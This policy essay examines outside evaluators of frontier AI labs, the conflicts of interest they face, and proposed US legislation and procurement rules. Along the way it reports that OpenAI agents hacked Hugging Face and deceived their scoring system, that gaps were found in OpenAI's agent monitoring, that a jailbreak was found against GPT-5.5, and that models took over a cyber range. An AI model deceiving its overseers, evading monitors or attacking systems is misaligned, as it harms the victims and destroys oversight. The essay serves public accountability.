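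All but one of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), so they already accept limits on commercial work. They would still have conflicts of interest. A laboratory that helped build Anthropic's filter shouldn't be the only judge of whether it works. Some laboratories are also customers. In January 2025, Los Alamos agreed to run OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers. A customer has less reason than a seller to overlook a model's faults, but it may not welcome a finding that would force it to stop using the model.

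### METR and other private assessors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how capable and how dangerous frontier models are. It has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write out before they answer.

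METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier labs. It depends mainly on other donors and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept a significant amount of free use of the labs' models. If a lab ended that free use, METR would have to find money to pay for the usage or run fewer tests.

METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. For comparison, the Pentagon paid Aerospace $363 million in 1994. Philanthropy could probably support a larger effort than METR's, since Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, received a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026.

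Assessors need money partly to pay salaries. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an online post that METR competes with the labs for the same people because it has to follow increasingly complicated safety arguments.

Several other organizations do related work:

- **Apollo Research** studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It has contributed to the safety documents that developers publish with new models, including OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. It also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, which could give it a reason to find a lab's own monitoring inadequate.
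- **Transluce** is a nonprofit that investigates AI behavior and builds tools for other people to do so.
- **Redwood Research**, also a nonprofit, studies how to keep a model under control even if nobody can be sure it is trustworthy.
- **Irregular** is a security company that measures how well models can hack.

Accenture, the consulting firm, has far more funding for its work than METR. In September 2026 Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, where they will try to make new models misbehave and test the safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, about 13 times what METR hoped to raise for its main work in 2026.

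Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although it said that pooled or government money would be better and that neither existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the lab they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so the firm as a whole hardly depends on Anthropic's fees. But the people who run its evaluation practice or sell Claude-based services to clients might depend on Anthropic.

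### Hacking tests that outsiders can design and score

The labs' best argument that they are indispensable is that they know their models better than anyone else. That argument looks weakest for hacking, where government testers have designed hard tests. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, gives a model initial access to one and measures how far it gets. The institute says these ranges have lacked some features of well-defended companies, such as staff who respond to an attack and a penalty for setting off alarms.

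On December 1, 2026, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over the range's network in every run they completed, without human help. The network was hardened, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

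The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, so the result doesn't show that either model would get into a closely watched corporate network. Both models still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the institute thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate them "Critical" under the company's safety framework.

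Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware for some tasks, reported that the model had a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, called Elite. Irregular and the institute used different methods, so they are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

The institute could choose its tests and score the results without OpenAI's help. But it ran the models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, so OpenAI presumably arranged it. With the safeguards on, a model might refuse to attack, and the testers would learn little about what it could do if someone got around the safeguards.

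The institute also needs a lab's cooperation to check whether the lab has fixed its safeguards. When it tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, its researchers took six hours to find a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem, according to The Decoder.

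Assessors have more freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 CAISI downloaded and tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most capable American models are closed, and the labs have stronger ones they haven't released, so assessors don't have this freedom with the models that worry people most.

### What assessors found inside the labs

Somebody has to compare a lab's public account with its internal evidence to check whether the lab has described its own situation accurately, because tests of a finished model can't show this. METR has made this comparison several times for Anthropic, which publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

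Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its evidence included a survey about how people inside the company used the model. In its review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to support much of a conclusion. It accepted that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

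One miscounted answer can matter in a small survey, and a reader of the public report couldn't have noticed it. METR's staff didn't need secret information to make the broader criticism, because they knew from earlier research how unreliable such surveys are. An outsider can have that kind of expertise even when a lab lacks it.

The August 2026 report led to a more important disagreement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor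 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

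Also on November 5, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

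The pollution auditors in Gujarat also tended to report figures just under a limit. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because it gave METR a franker version than it published, which an auditor with something to hide would hardly have done. Still, Anthropic chose the public wording and had an interest in staying below its own threshold. Readers learned about the doubt only because someone without that interest had seen both versions.

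At OpenAI, METR examined the company's precautions rather than its reports. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch AI agents working inside the company. They had deep access and found several weaknesses. They also found that the monitoring did not cover an important part of training when they started. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to that kind of training for its most capable models. METR's home page lists a similar exercise at Anthropic.

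No test of a released model would have revealed these gaps, because they were in OpenAI's procedures. Its own engineers could have found them, and may have known about some already. The outsiders helped because they had no deadline for shipping the model and could tell the public about the gaps.

Outsiders can also investigate after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher then examined the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had shared an unapproved message board, and that some had put days of effort into deceiving the system that scored them.

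The three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, as the text reposted by beSpacific (2026) explains. They found out a great deal in that time, but they concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period that OpenAI itself had defined as the incident.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised something similar. Both companies also signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside evaluators. The agreements that followed were quite different.

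| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for a team of six | An agreed task and set of materials for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions of sensitive information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their results, but Transluce can't publish any about internal-only models |

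Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's staff have company equipment and desks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

These terms improved on METR's earlier ones, which applied to the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published five days after the announcement. The reviewers had seen only the internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But readers have to trust that the reviewers did not soften the draft in advance to keep Anthropic from blocking it.

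OpenAI chose METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for the work described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, remarked in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this sounds a lot like contract work.

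The most detailed public terms for outside assessment are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to examine some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member in advance and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

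A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the point independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved for such conversations approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

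That could discourage the conversations most likely to reveal a problem. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

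Employees may also have been nervous. A month earlier OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this. Whoever is right, a colleague deciding whether to talk frankly to an assessor would probably think about the firings.

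EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can work against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its September principles for assessors call for time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes an exploitable weakness, but a long one could keep a finding from the public until the model has been on sale for months. Anthropic's review for redactions also takes time, though Anthropic can't use it to veto a METR report.

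Even without a veto, a lab can redact much of an assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November estimate, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. OpenAI's assessors can do much the same, and Transluce's complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public still cannot see the redacted evidence, so it has to trust the assessor's conclusion.

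Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, has argued against relying too much on private judgments of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra wrote that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for outsiders simply to "verify" or "audit" a lab's claims, because there are no settled methods and the labs don't make claims in a standard form that anyone could check. If so, other researchers need to see the evidence and debate what it means, and an assessor's approval is not a substitute.

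### Money, access and knowledge

An assessor can depend on a lab for income, for access to models and records, or for the knowledge needed to understand them. A conflict-of-interest rule mainly helps with the financial dependence.

Such a rule would have to cover more than section 207 does, because Accenture isn't Anthropic's affiliate. A copy of the Pentagon's bar would cover Goodfire only if a lab bought the company, which is plausible. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which declined. A rule about fees, investments and large commercial relationships could cover both Accenture and Goodfire, and a central fund like Gujarat's could pay assessors without letting the labs choose them.

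Barring evaluators from taking labs' money would not remove every possible conflict of interest. METR accepts no fees from labs, but some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a shared research center that also hosts lab employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure of these ties and thinks an accountant with such connections might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

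METR's reviews are a partial answer. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice, so people with friends at a company can evidently still criticize it, although nobody outside can tell what they left unsaid. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic gave up its veto voluntarily and OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, and METR could only describe those decisions.

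Outside assessors therefore need a legal right of access. If the Navy's relationship with Calder went badly, the Navy would still own the missiles it had bought for testing, and it could have written a right to the test data into the builder's contract. An AI assessor usually has no comparable ownership or contractual right. A government that buys a model can require access in the purchase contract, but that would do little about models a lab uses only for its own research, which were the subject of METR's main findings in 2026. Only a law could reliably give assessors access to those models without the lab's consent, and members of Congress have proposed several such laws.

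A right of access would also make the assessors' security more important. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR credential for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes no sensitive information leaked but called both incidents near-misses. A lab required to give assessors access could fairly ask the government to set security standards for them.

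Outsiders seem to have more expertise than the labs' defenders suggest, though neither a conflict rule nor a right of access would by itself supply what they lack. The UK institute can build a difficult hacking test, METR's staff can spot a weak survey, and the national laboratories know more about nuclear weapons than any AI company. Outsiders most often lack information about a particular model, such as which tests its developer trained it on. A right to see training records and question staff would provide much of that information. People also move between labs and assessors, which spreads expertise but could make an assessor lenient toward a likely future employer, so OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

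If Cotra is right, the labs also lack a settled method for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. An agency that excluded them from the final judgment would therefore lose less than the Navy would by turning away the only engineers who had built a working seeker. The agency would still want lab staff present to explain what they had done, because an outsider who misreads a training record could be confidently wrong about the model.

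## How a separation rule for frontier AI could be written

Congress could extend the Pentagon's bar on advisers to AI by changing a few words, but the bar's main terms are written for a product like a missile, which one program buys for one purpose.

### The rule's terms applied to AI

"Weapon system" is the easiest term to replace. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* defines SETA and major subcontractors but not weapon systems. The omission hardly matters for a missile, but it leaves unclear whether a language model counts, because the same model can summarize maintenance records for one office and help another choose targets. A rule for AI could instead cover any frontier model the government buys and any product that depends on one.

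The drafters could borrow a definition of those models from the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in July. The definition covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts an existing model). The official in charge could raise that number but not lower it, so a future model that reached the same ability with less computing might not be covered.

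"Development or production" is harder to apply to AI. A missile program moves from one to the other on a recognizable date, but labs keep changing a model after they release it, and another copy costs almost nothing to make. One company may also train the model, while another fine-tunes it on military data, as Scale AI did with Meta's Llama 3, and a cloud company runs it. All of them gain if the Pentagon picks that model, so the rule should list training, fine-tuning, hosting and resale as covered activities.

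The rule should also exempt a lab that hands over a model only for testing. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" similarly exempts access meant mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

A rule for frontier AI would need to drop the size test for subcontracts. In a $2 billion program, a model license might cost $50 million, below the $55 million threshold, even though nothing in the system would work without the model.

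Whether a company counts as an "affiliate" depends on control, and much of the money in AI comes from investors who don't control the companies they fund. Google owns part of Anthropic and also sells its own models. If Google advised on a purchase, it could gain from a win by either company, but Anthropic would not be its affiliate. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate doesn't help, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a company that owns another directly, which is probably a drafting error. The same bill has a better test for auditors, which is whether either company has a financial interest in the other. A rule for advisers could use that test and ignore stakes below, say, 1 percent.

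### One model, many programs

The word "program" causes the most trouble. Letting Calder's group sell seekers for an Air Force missile does little harm, because that missile is a different weapon and the Air Force writes its own requirements for it.

Suppose instead that a lab helps the Army choose a language model for its logistics system and writes the tests that candidates must pass. The Navy then wants a model for planning operations, and it reuses many of the Army's tests because they already exist and the candidates are the same few models. The lab can compete for the Navy's contract because it never advised the Navy, even though it wrote some of the tests the Navy will use to choose a model.

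The drafters could fix this by barring an adviser from every Pentagon program that uses a frontier model. A lab would then have to give up the whole military market, whereas Calder's group gives up one missile. Hardly any lab would accept that, and any that did would probably have few military sales to lose.

A narrower rule would bar a company from supplying a model only in purchases that relied on a requirement or test it had written, or on results it had scored. If a lab had written some of the Army's tests and the Navy wanted to reuse them, the Navy would have to either replace that lab's tests or exclude the lab from the purchase. Contracting officers would need a record of who wrote what. The restriction could end after about two years, since test questions leak and become too easy for newer models.

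This wouldn't cover every conflict of interest. If the lab persuaded the Army that language models are the right tool for logistics, other services might adopt the same view without copying any of the lab's work. The Pentagon would need somebody who doesn't sell language models to advise it on that broader choice.

### What the bar would cost a lab

Suppose the Pentagon plans to spend $2 billion on an AI system for planning military operations. Four labs could build it, and each has an equal chance of winning the contract. The winner would make a 10 percent margin, or $200 million, so each lab's expected profit is $50 million.

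The Pentagon also wants an adviser to write the requirements and score the bids. It offers $100 million for the work, and the adviser would make a profit of 8 percent, or $8 million. The table compares a lab's choices.

| The lab's choice | Expected profit from advising | Expected profit from building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete to build, and don't advise | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
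| Advise and accept the bar | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |
| Advise with an exception | $8 million | $50 million | $58 million |
| Advise with an exception, and raise its chance of winning to 35 percent | $8 million | $70 million | $78 million |

Under the bar, a lab that took the advisory contract would give up an expected $50 million to earn $8 million, so all four would decline. Each would also benefit if a rival accepted, because each of the other three would then have a one-in-three chance of winning, worth about $67 million.

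The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. With a 5 percent margin on the system, the bar would still cost a lab $25 million. The program would have to shrink to $320 million before advising paid as well as competing. To make up for the lost chance to compete with a larger fee, the Pentagon would need a $625 million advisory contract at an 8 percent fee.

The least realistic assumption is that the four labs have equal chances of winning. A lab with less than a 4 percent chance would do better as the adviser, so if any lab volunteered, it would probably be the weakest of the four. That undercuts the main reason for wanting a lab's advice. A firm with no model to sell would give up nothing by advising, so it would take the contract for the $8 million.

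Under the present rule, the official decides whether to grant an exception while the company is still only in line to win the advisory contract, and bidders can generally withdraw before award. A lab could therefore ask for an exception, withdraw if it was refused, and lose only the cost of preparing a bid, so all four labs would probably apply. If a lab had to commit itself before it knew the official's decision, it would need to be at least 84 percent sure of getting an exception.

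Their applications would also put pressure on the official, who could get a leading lab's advice only by granting an exception. The lab that got one would have a strong reason to use its position to improve its chance of winning. Each added percentage point would be worth $2 million, so four points would be worth as much as its entire profit from the advice.

### Five designs for the same purchase

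The Pentagon could organize the advice on this $2 billion purchase in at least five ways.

| Design | Conflict that remains | Knowledge lost | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2009 bar, with no exception granted | Fees from labs, minority stakes and small subcontracts | Much of what the labs' current engineers know | Firms and research centers with no model to sell |
| The bar with its exception | The adviser's whole stake in the sale | What the other three labs won't show a rival | All four labs |
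| Labs assess each other | A reason to fail a rival, or to trade favors | What a lab won't show its assessor | Labs, if the Pentagon makes it a condition of bidding |
| Labs inform an independent assessor | Slanted or incomplete help | Whatever the labs manage to hold back | All four labs and an assessor |
| A research center or agency does the work | A wish to please its sponsor | Recent practice inside the labs | Specialists willing to work for its pay |

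The Pentagon would lose less knowledge under the plain bar than the table may suggest. The definition of SETA excludes supervised industry help with work statements, so the Pentagon could ask all four labs what was wrong with its draft requirements and still let them bid, but it couldn't ask them to evaluate the bids.

The bar and its exception would suit a lab less well than they suit Calder. Calder's mitigation plan could at least separate its advising engineers from a sister company that makes seekers. A lab's advisers would work for a company whose main product was the one they were advising on, and they would probably use that product to write their advice. The lab could put them in another building, but it would be hard to find a part of the company that didn't depend on sales of the model. The Pentagon would get one lab's full knowledge, but the other three labs would be reluctant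 to show unreleased models to an adviser that was bidding against them.

Labs could probably assess each other competently, and OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to do so in 2025. But in a competition for one contract, a lab that got a rival disqualified would raise its own chance of winning from one in four to one in three, an expected gain of about $17 million. In safety testing, where every model can pass, labs could instead be too lenient, because two labs that expected to test each other again the next year would both benefit from going easy. The Pentagon could reduce both risks by accepting only findings that a neutral team had reproduced, but it would then still have to pay for a neutral team.

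In the fourth design, the $100 million goes to an assessor that sells no models and has no financial interest in any lab. The labs supply data, tools and people, but the assessor chooses the tests and writes the findings. If each lab lends five engineers for a year at a cost of $1 million each, it spends $5 million, a tenth of what the competition is worth to it. The Pentagon could therefore require this help from every bidder and expect all four to agree.

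The current rule might unintentionally forbid this arrangement. An engineer who helped evaluate test data would be doing one of the ten SETA activities, so the bar could apply to the engineer's employer. The drafters would need an exclusion for staff who supply information under the assessor's direction, similar to the one for work statements.

The assessor would also have to keep its final test questions secret from the lent engineers, because their lab could train its model to answer them. The engineers could still propose tests and explain strange results. Each lab would tend to propose tests that its own model passes. With four labs proposing tests, some of that bias would cancel out, but any bias they all share would remain. For example, none of them would be likely to suggest that the Pentagon could plan operations more cheaply with ordinary software.

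A research center or government agency could do the whole job itself. Its staff could test any model they could access, but they would fall behind on how labs train and adapt their newest models unless the labs had to share that too. In practice, a center would probably become the assessor in the fourth design. The $100 million would fund a center the size of Britain's AI Security Institute for only a little more than a year, so the Pentagon would do better to hire part of an existing center than to found one for a single purchase.

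### Proposals for a public research center or agency

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for AI would work much as the Aerospace Corporation does for spacecraft, except that it would not sell models and would need access to the labs' secrets. An existing national laboratory could do the work.

A House draft of June 2026 came fairly close to this. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and private companies, to evaluate what models can do and where they are weak. The testbeds would differ from the FFRDC model because they would include private partners. If an AI company helped run a testbed that evaluated its own model, the drafters would still have to decide who wrote the findings.

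Other proposals would give the work to government staff:

- In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program inside the Energy Department, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. Developers above a set level of computing power would have to submit their models before selling them.
- In the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a science-policy group urges the Pentagon to run its own tests in place of those led by vendors, and to keep testing systems after it buys them. The proposal nevertheless calls the Pentagon's testing work with Scale AI promising, though Scale also sells military AI.
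- An executive order, EO 14409, set up classified government assessments of frontier models. A fellow at the federation is working on adding independent assessment and published criteria for the government's "trusted partners", according to its announcement *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

The usual objections to government testing concern money and speed. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, describes a House draft that would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at least ten times its fiscal 2024 funding, though mostly for supervising private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. A lab would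 therefore have no reason to help the evaluators finish on time. The institute also points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's staffing.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private assessors because "the tests don't exist yet" and researchers will have to invent them quickly. That is a fair point about the science, but private assessors would have to invent the same tests. Their advantage is that they can hire faster and pay more than the civil service, though an FFRDC can do some of that too.

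### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three broad bills on frontier AI, which concern the safety of models in general, not weapons purchases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would assess the models | Terms for release |
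|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the labs | Models must meet standards the government sets |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the design in which an agency does the work itself. Its evaluators would test models both before a lab used them internally and before release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself", and Celeste Maloy, the bill's one Republican sponsor, wanted "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work.

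Government evaluators who spend years inside a lab may adopt its views or hope for a job there. The sponsors could limit this by rotating evaluators and restricting where they work next. A bigger weakness is that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and wanted the law to require every company to have them. The bill would rely on private organizations for this monitoring, so their independence would depend on who chose them, who paid them and what else they sold.

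The July version of the FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of private assessor. An auditor would check each year whether a large developer was following its own published safety framework. For the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a verification organization would also judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

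The developer would hire the auditor and could pay it, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. This rule is broader than section 207's test of control and would have kept Scale from auditing Meta. But it would let the developer control the auditor's fee, as Gujarat let companies do before its reform.

The terms for verification organizations are stricter:

- The Commerce Department could license one only after finding that it had shown its independence from the AI industry as a whole, and not just from the lab it was assessing.
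- It would have to report its sources of funding and revenue, and check its own staff and leaders for conflicts.
- It would lose its license if a later change compromised its independence.
- It would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix that the developer failed to make.

The last term works a little like the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, because it gives the organization a reason to find faults. The organization might list every conceivable weakness to protect itself. Its judgment would also be much harder to recheck than a pollution reading. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could weigh those very differently.

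The bill's definitions don't specify what counts as independence from the AI industry. A strict reading could exclude Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, and perhaps even METR, because it uses the labs' models for free. That would leave few assessors to license. A loose reading would let in firms that hope to win other work from the labs.

The bill leaves the details to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the definitions creates this official's job. The bill also requires GAO to report each year on whether assessors remain independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Pentagon's 2010 rule has no comparable check.

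Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that licensed verifiers would compete and improve their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case about the expertise and capacity of private specialists. Competition helps if the customer wants an accurate answer, but if a lab picks its own verifier, verifiers may compete to be lenient, and the government could deter them only by threatening to revoke their licenses. A central fund like Gujarat's would remove that incentive.

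In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations went further, asking for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. The demand for government standards resembles the concern about biased ground rules. An independent auditor who checks a lab against the lab's own framework can only determine whether the lab followed it, even if the framework requires too little.

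Labs are also trying to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic's position was like Calder's when Calder drafted requirements, except that lawmakers knew whose draft they were reading and could ask others for theirs.

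The labs may have to pick auditors before any of these bills becomes law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.
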